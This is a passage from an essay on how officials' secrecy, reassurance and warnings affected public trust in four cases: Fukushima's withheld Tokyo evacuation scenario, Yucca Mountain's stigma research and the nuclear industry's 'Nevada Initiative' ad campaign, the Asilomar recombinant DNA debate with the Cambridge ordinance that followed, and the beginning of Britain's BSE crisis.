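The Japan Times' *Cabinet kept alarming nuke report secret* (2012) reports that a few senior officials saw the scenario, and that the government then treated it as Kondo's personal paper so that it could deny having such a document. In public, Kan and other officials insisted that there was no need to prepare for a wider evacuation. Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the crisis, later said that they had feared causing "excessive and unnecessary worry" and that residents would have had time to get out. In the Associated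 Press' *Japan official faults nuke design, defends secrecy*, Kondo said residents would have had a week or two, but added that politicians had decided to keep the document secret.

The point about time is the better of Hosono's two arguments. If people could have waited a week and still escaped, early publication would have saved no lives and might have started a dangerous rush from the city. But the argument depends on officials ordering the evacuation promptly, and their conduct closer to the plant gives reason to doubt that they would have. A government computer system called SPEEDI had identified high-risk areas where thousands of people were still living, but officials did not use its results to order evacuations. They later said the data had not been accurate enough.

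The document stayed secret for nine months. The *Mainichi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, published an outline in December 2011, and Hosono implicitly acknowledged the document in early January. The Japan Times says it obtained a copy from the Cabinet Office under the information disclosure law. Later that month the Associated Press got a copy from an anonymous official and reported that the government was still refusing to make it public. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the confusion surely didn't help the government look open.

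An official panel had already concluded in December that communication about risk during the disaster could not be called "proper at all". The Star-Advertiser's *Officials feared evacuation of Tokyo after 2011 tsunami* summarises a separate inquiry, which found that Kan's staff kept assuring the public that things were under control while advisers discussed evacuating the capital. Quintana, in the *Asia-Pacific Journal*, adds that a crisis task force chaired by the prime minister kept no records of its meetings.

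These are the judgements of investigators and journalists, none of whom reports a survey of how far the Japanese public trusted the government or nuclear experts before and after the scenario came out. The size of any loss of trust is therefore unknown. The public had not heard of the scenario between March and December 2011, so it cannot have caused any loss of trust in those months. The accident, the evacuations, the early denials that the reactors had melted or the handling of SPEEDI may have done so. Only a further fall in 2012 could be a response to the withheld scenario, and by then other revelations were coming out too.

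Americans also watched the Fukushima accident, but their own government had not misled them about it. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll in which 38 per cent said Fukushima had made them less likely to support new plants, while 57 per cent said it had made no difference. In September 2011, American supporters of nuclear energy still outnumbered opponents by almost two to one. Even if support fell further in Japan, that would not prove secrecy was to blame, since Japan also had the contaminated land and the evacuees. Kasperson argues that distrust of institutions helps to amplify concern about radiation, so secrecy may affect perceived risk as well as trust.

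The one reaction on record to the prospect of losing Tokyo is Prime Minister Kan's. The Independent's *Revealed* reports that the thought of an uninhabitable capital turned him against nuclear power. He had felt that fear in the first week of the crisis, before Kondo wrote the scenario, when three reactors were melting down and the danger was easy to imagine.

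## Nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain and the stigma of a place

Kondo's scenario for Tokyo dealt with land that radiation would make unsafe. In the 1980s, Nevada officials worried that their state could lose visitors and investors simply because people would come to think of it as a nuclear dump. The proposed dump was at Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock about 90 miles from Las Vegas.

Spent reactor fuel remains dangerous for more than 100,000 years, and American experts have proposed burying it deep underground since the late 1950s. In 1986 the Department of Energy narrowed its search to sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington, and the governors of all three states sued. In December 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. Opponents called the law the "Screw Nevada" bill, and in 1989 the state legislature made it illegal to store high-level waste in Nevada. Many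 technical experts found this resistance baffling. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, by Slovic, Flynn and Layman, quotes the physicist Harold Lewis, who had chaired the review of the Reactor Safety Study, as calling waste disposal a "non-risk".

### How a stigma forms

In *Coping with Stigma*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) explain stigma through images and feelings. When people think of a place, images come to mind, and experience has attached a good or bad feeling to each one. A bad feeling works as an alarm, so people keep away, often without considering how likely harm is. Smells, accidents and ugly landscapes can all create bad images, but Kunreuther and Slovic consider the news media by far the largest source. They add that some stigma is useful, since a restaurant with poor hygiene deserves to lose customers.

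Technical reassurance seldom removes a stigma, because the feeling does not depend on the odds. Rasmussen's figures likewise persuaded few people about reactors. Experts told people living near a Los Angeles-area landfill that its smell was harmless, and a state survey found no difference in deaths, cancer or liver disease between their community and others. Many residents still believed the landfill threatened their health, and local property values suffered. Even a buyer who accepts the survey has a reason to offer less for a house there, because the next buyer may not.

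Experts also disagree, and each side in a dispute can find one who supports it. Kunreuther and Slovic think one expert's warning may be enough to stigmatise a place even when many other experts see little danger, though they do not test this directly.

Reassurance also depends on trust in whoever gives it. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990). Respondents' willingness to accept the repository depended especially on how serious they considered the risk to future generations and how much they trusted the Energy Department to manage the site safely.

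### Six images of Las Vegas

Nevada's nuclear waste office, which opposed the project, paid researchers to find out whether a repository could hurt the state's economy. They first asked people directly in a national survey. In it, 41 per cent said that a repository 100 miles away would make a place less desirable for attending a convention, and 73 per cent said the same about raising a family. The researchers did not trust these answers, because people may not know what will influence decisions they make many years later.

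Slovic, Layman and colleagues (1991) instead used an indirect method, described in *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*. In 1988 interviewers telephoned about 400 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, and asked for the first six thoughts or images that came to mind for San Diego, Las Vegas, Denver and Los Angeles. Respondents rated each of their images from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive), and the researchers added up the ratings for each city.

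One respondent's images of Las Vegas were "rowdy town" (−2), "busy town" (−1), "casinos" (−1), "bright lights" (−1), "too much gambling" (−2) and "out of the way" (0), which add up to −7. San Diego scored +10, Denver +1 and Los Angeles −9. The respondent ranked the cities for a weekend holiday in the same order as their scores.

A second Phoenix survey did the same for four states, and a third asked roughly 400 business executives around the country about cities where they might open or expand a business. The Phoenix interviewers also asked for images of an "underground nuclear waste storage facility". These are some of the answers from 402 people.

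| Type of image | Mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Danger ("toxic", "unsafe") | 179 |
| Death or sickness | 107 |
| General dislike ("bad", "ugly") | 99 |
| Pollution | 97 |
| War | 62 |
| Radiation | 59 |
| Fear | 55 |
| Nevada or Las Vegas | 34 |
| Necessity | 17 |

The scores predicted preferences well. They correctly predicted a respondent's favourite holiday city 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and were about as accurate for jobs and retirement. They predicted the executives' first choice 47 per cent of the time. Sixteen to 18 months later, the researchers reached about 260 of the original 802 Phoenix respondents and asked where they had been on holiday. The estimated chance that a respondent had visited a state rose from 7 per cent for the lowest 1988 scores to 61 per cent for the highest.

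These results show that people visit places they like, but they do not show that one new image would put people off. To do that, the repository would first have to become part of how people pictured Las Vegas, and in 1988 it had not. Of more than 1,500 images of the city, two were nuclear, and fewer than a quarter of respondents in either Phoenix survey knew which state the government was considering for the repository.

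The best evidence that it might happen came from the nuclear weapons test site next to Yucca Mountain. About a tenth of the people in the states survey gave a nuclear image for Nevada, usually related to bombs or testing. Of these 39 people, 49 per cent ranked Nevada last of the four states for a holiday, compared with 27 per cent of the others. But the group was small, and its members may have disliked Nevada for other reasons.

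### The losses that did not appear

William Metz made the main objection to this research in *Potential Negative Impacts of Nuclear Activities on Local Economies* (1994). Metz, who worked at Argonne, a laboratory that did research for the Energy Department, argued that people say in surveys that they would avoid nuclear sites, but their choices about where to live and spend money do not match those answers. Tourism in Las Vegas grew strongly while the government was exploding nuclear weapons at the test site.

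O'Connor (2001) extended the argument in *Are Fear and Stigmatization Likely, and How Do They Matter*, a review for the department's environmental impact statement. O'Connor reasoned that if the repository was going to scare off investors and newcomers, some should already have been staying away, because Congress's choice of site was widely known. Instead, southern Nevada was attracting both. Hershey Park, an amusement park 11 miles from Three Mile Island, was still setting attendance records.

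O'Connor also cited a research review which found that attitudes predict behaviour well only when the question is specific, the decision is near in time and the matter is important to the person. A question about holidays near a repository that might open decades later fails to meet at least the second condition.

Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994), in *Stigma Happens*, had already replied to Metz that their case rested on images, not stated intentions. They expected losses to follow events such as accidents or publicised mismanagement, which an unbuilt repository had little chance to produce. They also said that Las Vegas's growth did not rule out a loss, because the city might have grown faster without the project. Publicity about a risk had caused financial losses elsewhere. In 1989, fear that Alar, a chemical used on apples, could cause cancer led millions of Americans to stop buying the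 fruit, and wholesale prices fell by about a third within a year.

They were right that growth alone proves little. But by their own account the Nevada research had never forecast a specific loss, so it would be hard to use any economic record as evidence against it. Camacho (2026) notes in *After 16 years, DOE resumes search for nuclear waste solution* that the Obama administration halted the project, so the most direct test never happened. The evidence can still rule out a large loss from the announcement of the site alone.

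The political scientist Hank Jenkins-Smith, whose work O'Connor summarises, offered a reason why even an open repository might do less harm than the image research suggested. In surveys paid for by the Energy Department, people with bad feelings about nuclear images of Nevada also tended to dislike its gambling and entertainment, so those most likely to be put off had little wish to visit anyway. However, Slovic, Layman and colleagues had found that people who loved gambling were as sensitive as everyone else to their other images of Las Vegas. A nuclear image could therefore still deter gamblers who formed one and felt bad about it, but Jenkins-Smith's results suggest that fewer gamblers would feel that way.

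House prices are a better test because they reflect what people did. Metz and Clark's *The Effect of Decisions About Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (1997) examined sales within 15 miles of two Californian nuclear plants and found that decisions to store spent fuel there had no effect on prices. Gawande and Jenkins-Smith analysed 9,432 sales in South Carolina, where trains had carried spent fuel from abroad amid heavy publicity. In urban Charleston County, homes five miles from the route gained nearly 3 per cent in value relative to homes beside it. Two other, more rural counties showed no effect.

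The Charleston figure also suggests that some people can predict such effects reasonably well. Appraisers and bankers in southern Nevada had told consultants to expect a drop of 2 to 3.5 per cent for homes within a mile of a waste route. They were making a judgement similar to those in their daily work, while holidaymakers were imagining a distant future.

### "Air cover" for the repository

In 1991, while researchers were studying how the repository might damage Nevada's image, the nuclear industry's trade group, the American Nuclear Energy Council, began a campaign to improve the repository's image. The campaign, called the Nevada Initiative, cost $9 million according to CANWIN (1993), the newsletter of a citizens' group opposed to the repository. Most of the details come from *Nevada Bets Against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995), which is also hostile to the industry but quotes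 its documents at length.

The campaign's managers wanted to reduce fears about safety first and promote nuclear energy afterwards. Their plan described television adverts as "air cover". They also planned to hire local reporters to give other journalists the industry's side, and to form a "scientific truth response team" of Energy Department scientists. A campaign consultant trained these scientists to answer critics.

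The adverts began in October 1991, narrated by Ron Vitto, a popular former sportscaster. One showed a train hitting a lorry at high speed to demonstrate that the waste container would survive. In others, department scientists explained that nuclear waste would not explode.

Three weeks later the industry's own pollsters found that 72 per cent of Nevadans had seen the adverts. Of those viewers, fewer than 15 per cent said the adverts had made them more supportive of the repository, 32 per cent said less supportive, and almost half did not believe the adverts. Yet 73.8 per cent of those polled said they would vote against the repository, almost exactly the same share as before the campaign.

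These figures suggest that opposition had hardly changed, although CANWIN claimed it had risen. Many people who said the adverts had made them less supportive were probably already opponents and used the question to express their dislike of the campaign. The adverts clearly failed to increase acceptance, but there is little sign that they reduced it.

A few weeks after that poll, a utility executive leaked the campaign plan and a confidential letter asking power companies to pay for it. A vice-president of the trade group had said in televised testimony that the adverts were meant only "to inform and educate the public". News reports contrasted this statement with the plan's language about "checkmate" against anti-nuclear forces. Nevada officials attacked the campaign for weeks. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied the adverts' narrator as "Ron Ditto", and a restaurant advertised a tomato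 that had survived being hit by a train.

In June 1992 researchers from two universities asked Nevadans how the adverts had affected their trust in the repository programme. Only 3.3 per cent said their trust had risen, while almost 41 per cent said it had fallen. These changes were again self-reported, and by then the effects of the adverts and the leak were impossible to separate. The industry dropped the adverts.

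In *The Nevada Initiative*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) called the campaign a "risk communication fiasco". They blamed its managers for misunderstanding the dispute and covertly trying to manipulate opinion, but above all they blamed the lack of public trust. The timing supports their last point, because the November poll found widespread disbelief before the plan leaked. The leak then gave people who already doubted the adverts a good reason to do so.

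### Reassurance without trust

Distrust of the speaker can turn reassurance into evidence of danger. A Nevadan who trusted the programme could take the film of the train crash as evidence of a strong container, while one who did not might ask why the industry was spending millions to show it, and which tests the industry had left out. The polls are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it, because pollsters asked about support, belief and trust, not whether the waste seemed more dangerous after the adverts.

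Many Nevadans also thought the government had already made up its mind. KNPR's *Risk and Trust* (2002) reported a poll in which 83 per cent opposed the project and more than 40 per cent strongly disagreed that the federal research was honest. A large majority expected the repository to go ahead whatever the scientists concluded. To people who believe that, a favourable study is almost worthless as evidence, because they think the government would have produced one anyway.

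They had some grounds for this suspicion. According to CANWIN, when the department was asked for the scientific basis of its choice of three sites in 1986, it said it had destroyed its working drafts. That summer, the manager of the Yucca Mountain project told Congress it was inconceivable that researchers would find anything major enough to change the department's mind about the site. A task force set up by the energy secretary later concluded that distrust of the department was "not irrational" and would last a long time.

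The distrust has outlasted the project. In 2026 the department began inviting states to volunteer for nuclear sites, including waste storage. Nevada declined, and ExchangeMonitor's *Nevada has no interest in hosting DOE state lifecycle hub* (2026) reports that the head of the state's nuclear agency gave Yucca Mountain as the main reason. But Racker, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Why a Nevada congressional candidate is pro-Yucca Mountain*, interviewed a Republican candidate who still supports the repository.

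The Yucca Mountain case is weaker evidence about candid warnings, because the industry's campaign, like the summary of the Reactor Safety Study, was meant to reassure. An honest account of the worst case might have done better, or the same people might have disbelieved it too.

The dire scenarios came from the repository's opponents. In 2002 Nevada paid for a television advert in Vermont that showed a waste lorry to menacing music and warned of accidents and terrorist attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ads Aim to Sway Senators on Yucca Dump*. Kunreuther and Slovic describe a similar tactic in Oxnard, California, where a company wanted to build a liquefied natural gas terminal in the 1970s. Opponents circulated maps of possible explosions with death tolls but no probabilities, and every resident could find their house under a cloud of gas on at least one map. Federal officials put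 the odds of one scenario, with 130,000 deaths, at less than one in a number with more than 50 zeros, but California's legislature still passed a law that ruled out Oxnard. The maps may well have reduced acceptance of the terminal, but Kunreuther and Slovic report no survey of whether residents trusted the people who circulated them.

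## The recombinant DNA debate: Asilomar and Cambridge, 1974 to 1977

In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists published a frightening scenario about their own experiments and asked colleagues to stop doing them. People who think scientists earn trust by raising the alarm themselves cite this case more than any other. At Yucca Mountain and in Oxnard, by contrast, the frightening scenarios came from the projects' opponents.

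Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides.

### A warning about their own work

The group's leader, Paul Berg of Stanford University, had already postponed one such experiment. In 1971 he planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After a microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, Berg consulted colleagues and put off that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the episode. Donald Fredrickson was director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, when it issued the federal safety rules.

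By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme had made DNA much easier to cut and join. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the academy gave the job to Berg. In July 1974 Berg's committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter with 11 signatures.

The signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They reasoned that because *E. coli* exchanges genes with other gut bacteria, some of which cause disease, new DNA might spread widely among people and perhaps make cancer more common.

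They described this as a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and gave no probability for it. The AEC's 1957 reactor study had also described a disaster without calculating its odds, but the biologists were asking for a halt that would delay their own work. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all observed the pause.

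### Four days at Asilomar

The pause was meant to last until an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the guests, about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries. Nearly all the guests were scientists, and a few were lawyers. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

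Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone and that the public had to take part in the decision. Participants at Asilomar received copies on the third day but never formally discussed the letter.

The organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say they deliberately left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses seemed remote. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, adds that nobody discussed biological weapons, although members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme.

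Participants hardly discussed money either. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and another university had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb, a historian of genetics, thinks that if this had become known, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

The meeting's main product was a scheme for matching levels of precaution to estimated danger, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Each level included the precautions of the levels below it.

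| Estimated risk | Added precautions | Example of an experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth, restricted access | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory | Putting animal virus DNA into bacteria |
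| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Giving the most virulent disease bacteria resistance to more drugs |

The newest part of the scheme was the use of weakened bacteria, which were unlikely to survive for long if they escaped through a drain or on someone's hands. The participants expected this precaution to cut the danger by many orders of magnitude, but they still ruled out some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

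Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and promised to revise them. The Reactor Safety Study gave odds that the government later disowned. Berg and colleagues were in a better position because they had only ranked the experiments and had said the ranking would change.

In the final vote, four or five people opposed the statement. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the 1974 letter. Watson now wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions, and Cohen refused to support a text whose wording he had not seen.

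The majority had reasons besides safety to agree. The night before, lawyers had described negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish the job themselves. Cobb likewise says they accepted rules because they feared the government would impose stricter ones.

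The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines for the research it funded, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Private companies did not have to follow them.

### "No recombination without representation"

That same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened a hearing on whether to allow the research at all.

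Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the university had announced a public meeting about it in a local newspaper's classified section. The notice described a renovation without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biology professors objected to the laboratory on safety grounds, and in June a weekly newspaper ran a cover story about "Biohazards at Harvard". An aide showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

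At the hearing, Vellucci told the scientists to avoid abbreviations because "We don't understand your alphabet", according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). The local newspaper Cambridge Day later reported that when people asked whether there was zero risk, the scientists answered in probabilities, which was poorly received. Residents picketed city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation", questioning the legitimacy of the decision as well as the safety of the laboratory.

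Some residents also took the scientists' caution as evidence against them. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people saw the voluntary pause and thought, "Where there's smoke, there's fire". He was recalling events from half a century ago, but one councillor, Saundra Graham, made a similar argument at the time, saying that scientists must be deeply divided if politicians had to settle the matter for them.

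On 7 July the council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. Extensions lengthened the delay to seven months, according to The Economist's *One city's concern*.

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he didn't want campaigners on the board because supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also ruled out geneticists because the dispute had begun among scientists and, in his view, few knowledgeable ones had an open mind. He appointed ordinary residents, including a nun from a local hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor and a former mayor.

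The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory designs and safety reports. Its members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. They required proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with some extra precautions. They added that scientists should not settle such questions among themselves.

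The board's recommendation did not persuade the leading opponents. Joseph Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the biologist George Wald was still explaining why he opposed the research on the night the board presented its verdict. Mayor Vellucci proposed a complete ban. When it failed, he voted for the board's rules, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, and they passed 9–0 on 7 February 1977.

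The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned P4 experiments. It required laboratories to test their organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to monitor workers' gut bacteria, and put a community representative on their safety committees. A city committee would inspect the laboratories. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close a laboratory. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had signed the 1974 letter and helped run Asilomar, complained to the university that the city was forbidding work that the NIH allowed.

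Eight other American cities and two states eventually passed their own laws. Members of Congress drafted national bills, but none became law, and the federal rules still did not cover companies. Harvard pressed for federal control of the standards in a 1978 House bill, largely because of its friction with Cambridge, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

New evidence had meanwhile made the danger look smaller. In 1977 a conference of specialists largely dismissed the fear that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous gut germ, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978.

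### Did openness win the public over?

Berg and Singer say the public debate eventually built agreement on a measured approach, though many scientists lost patience with it. In their account, officials accepted strict guidelines that they could loosen as knowledge grew, and scientists avoided restrictive national laws. After 20 years and millions of experiments, nobody had documented a hazard to public health.

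Berg and Singer, who both helped to organise Asilomar, cite no survey of public trust. The only poll Fredrickson mentions dates from 1973 and concerned public attitudes to institutions in general. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni concluded from it that friends of science had no grounds for "hysterical alarm". The poll predates the letter, so it cannot show how the letter affected public trust.

Without polls, the best evidence is how officials and residents behaved, and in the first few years their behaviour does not suggest that trust had grown. Fredrickson describes half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" after Asilomar. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) says it took biologists some years to gain officials' respect for their sense of responsibility. According to Distillations, an interviewer asked Berg about regrets during the uproar,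 and he declined to answer.

Critics of Asilomar doubt that the public ever had a fair chance to decide. They include Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who sat on the Cambridge board; the historian Susan Wright; and Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study science and democracy. In their view, scientists reduced a broad argument about genetic engineering to a technical question about containment, which kept scientists in control. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation may have secured the public's acquiescence for a time but eventually produced "reactive distrust".

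The critics are right about the narrowing, since Berg and Singer admit to it. Many people outside the meeting had a different worry, which better safety cabinets could not address. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a study of the American and German debates, finds that the public often saw recombinant DNA as the start of engineering human beings. It quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that mentioned the prospect of "armies of obedient slaves".

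But the Cambridge board also left out the larger questions. Its members wrote that the "philosophical issues" were "beyond the scope of our charge", and they added fairly modest precautions to the scientists' own scheme. Either the scheme was sensible enough to satisfy careful outsiders, or the scientists had already set the terms of the debate by the time residents had a say. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Sullivan had told the board to start by reviewing the federal guidelines and to consider only public health.

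Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to check. Later disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food, had their own causes, and no one can test whether a more inclusive meeting in the 1970s would have led to less distrust.

### Across the city line

A better test came a few years later, when companies began looking for laboratories around Boston. Most of the details are in Scheffler's history.

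In late 1980 a new firm, the Genetics Institute, chose a building in Somerville, next to Cambridge. Somerville had no recombinant DNA rules because it had no university laboratories doing this research. The firm told the city that the early fears had been illusory and blamed them on Marxists and publicity-seeking politicians. Its founder, Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made.

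About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and these assurances did not persuade them. An alderman brought up Asilomar. If the research had frightened scientists five years earlier, he asked, "how do you think it feels to people in Somerville?" The city would not issue a permit and considered banning the research, so the company looked elsewhere.

In Cambridge, another firm, Biogen, also alarmed some residents. A former member of the review board said she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". But the city already had an ordinance and people who knew how to apply it. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste and help pay for inspections, and in April 1981 the council passed revised rules by eight votes to one. When the company applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object.

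That June, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. City officials questioned the company, and its president took samples from the sewers. The new plant still opened the following year.

The scientists' original warning cannot explain why Cambridge accepted a laboratory and Somerville did not, since people in both cities had heard it. The alderman's question suggests that the warning alone made the research seem more dangerous. The safety record cannot explain the difference either, because by 1981 people in both cities had seen the same years pass without a known illness. That record probably mattered more over the following decades, when the spill at Biogen turned out to have harmed nobody.

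The rules and the review board are more likely explanations, but Cambridge adopted them together, so their effects are hard to separate. When the Genetics Institute next tried to open a laboratory in Boston, hundreds of residents came to hearings to question it. The city passed rules similar to those in Cambridge without first giving the question to a citizens' jury, and the firm was able to open its laboratory. Enforceable rules may therefore have been enough to get permission, but that does not mean residents trusted the company.

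The two companies also behaved differently. Biogen negotiated over sewage, while the Genetics Institute began by insulting its critics. That may have lost it some support in Somerville regardless of the rules. Cambridge had a financial motive as well. Before a public hearing in 1982, Vellucci privately told the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the firm in the city for its taxes and jobs.

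### A strict city that attracted companies

Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Feldman and Lowe argue in *Consensus from Controversy* (2008) that the strict ordinance and the open debate behind it helped anchor the industry there.

Biogen's documents support this. Its Swiss vice-president of finance preferred Cambridge partly because the fight over recombinant DNA had already ended there, while the outcome in nearby cities was still uncertain. The company worked with officials to restore the 1977 ordinance after the city discovered it had repealed the ordinance by mistake. Biogen mainly wanted to avoid annual permit reviews that might shut a plant after it had spent millions on it.

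Still, Biogen's American advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and the universities would have drawn companies to Cambridge under many different rules. Firms in California meanwhile grew quickly under lighter regulation. Cambridge's growth shows that a public fight and strict rules don't necessarily drive an industry away, but not that they created one.

It is also poor evidence of trust, because residents can tolerate a laboratory without trusting the people inside it. Once in the 1980s, the Cambridge fire department refused to enter Biogen's building when an alarm went off because it feared what was in the laboratories. According to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023), residents felt protected by the city's process and complained about noise, light and parking, while fear still drove debates in outlying towns. The department helps run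 that process, so it has an interest in reporting that residents feel protected.

### The promise and the petition

In February 2025 about 300 people, including activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. They discussed subjects ranging from biological weapons to AI. They produced 27 "entreaties" rather than one statement, and each entreaty needed the support of only a tenth of the participants.

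Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the 2025 meeting had a weaker result because its participants asked other people to act. In 1975 scientists had promised to restrain themselves, and a government agency could turn that promise into rules. The 2025 requests bound nobody and gave regulators no such commitment to work with. The same distinction applies to AI leaders who call on governments to slow development without stopping their own work. The essay finds little difference in the public's role, since at both meetings scientists chose the terms and the public was mostly an audience.

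The history of the 1970s supports the point about promises, with one complication. The scientists gave something up by pausing their research, which made their concern credible, but the pause also convinced some people in Cambridge that the danger was real. It did not calm them, and the city adopted stricter rules than the scientists had written for themselves.

Berg doubted in 2008 that a meeting like Asilomar could work again, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*. Cobb similarly argues, in discussing AI, that it is too late to do much to restrict a technology once large financial interests are involved. Biogen is a partial exception. It had investors and a plant to build, but it accepted inspections, fees and limits on its waste because it wanted to be in Cambridge and the city could keep it out.

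## Mad cow disease and genetically modified food in Britain

Biogen needed a city's permission to open a plant, but food producers depend on shoppers, who can quickly switch to other products. In the late 1980s, British ministers worried that shoppers would stop buying beef, because a new disease was killing the country's cattle and nobody knew whether people could catch it from the meat.

### Six years of reassurance

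Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, leaves a cow's brain full of tiny holes. The animal staggers, behaves strangely and dies. Government vets identified the disease in late 1986. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), it had become an epidemic because cattle feed contained protein from the remains of other cattle. Sheep had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries without any sign that it harmed people who ate lamb, so officials expected that BSE would not harm people either.

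In February 1989 an expert committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health. The committee also warned that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong, but gave no odds for this worst case. For years ministers cited the judgement and seldom mentioned the warning. Later in 1989 the government did ban the brain, spinal cord and several other cattle organs from human food as a precaution.

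In May 1990 the public learned that a pet cat had died of a BSE-like disease, which suggested BSE could infect other species. Some schools took beef off their menus. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter Cordelia a beefburger in front of press photographers. She refused it, according to the microbiologist Hugh Pennington, who reviewed the inquiry's report for the London Review of Books. On 17 May, Gummer told the Commons that "the best scientific opinion is that British beef is safe" (Hansard, 1990).

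That claim depended on slaughterhouses removing the banned organs properly. The BSE Inquiry found that some official statements left this condition out, so listeners could easily conclude that people could not catch BSE at all. The government did not hide the new findings that cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie, but it did not tell the public that they had changed its view of how likely human infection was.

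The assurances continued until the end of 1995, when the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk". Stephen Churchill, aged 19, had died that May. Doctors later recognised his illness as the first fatal case of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), the human form of BSE.

On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told the Commons that ten young people had developed the new disease and that BSE was the most likely cause. Sales of beef products fell by about 40 per cent almost at once. Six years of reassurance may have delayed that fall, but had not prevented it. A week after Dorrell's statement, the European Union banned exports of British beef. Shoppers returned to beef over the next few years, but the export ban lasted until 1999. Farmers Weekly's *Ex-ministers face criticism over BSE* repeats a *Daily Mail* estimate that the crisis had cost taxpayers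 £4.6 billion since the announcement.

### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The Labour government elected in 1997 set up an inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips, to examine how its predecessors had handled the disease. Phillips reported in October 2000, in 16 volumes. By then more than 80 people were dead or thought to be dying of vCJD, most of them young. Epidemiologists had calculated that year that the total might reach 136,000, but the British toll eventually came to 178.

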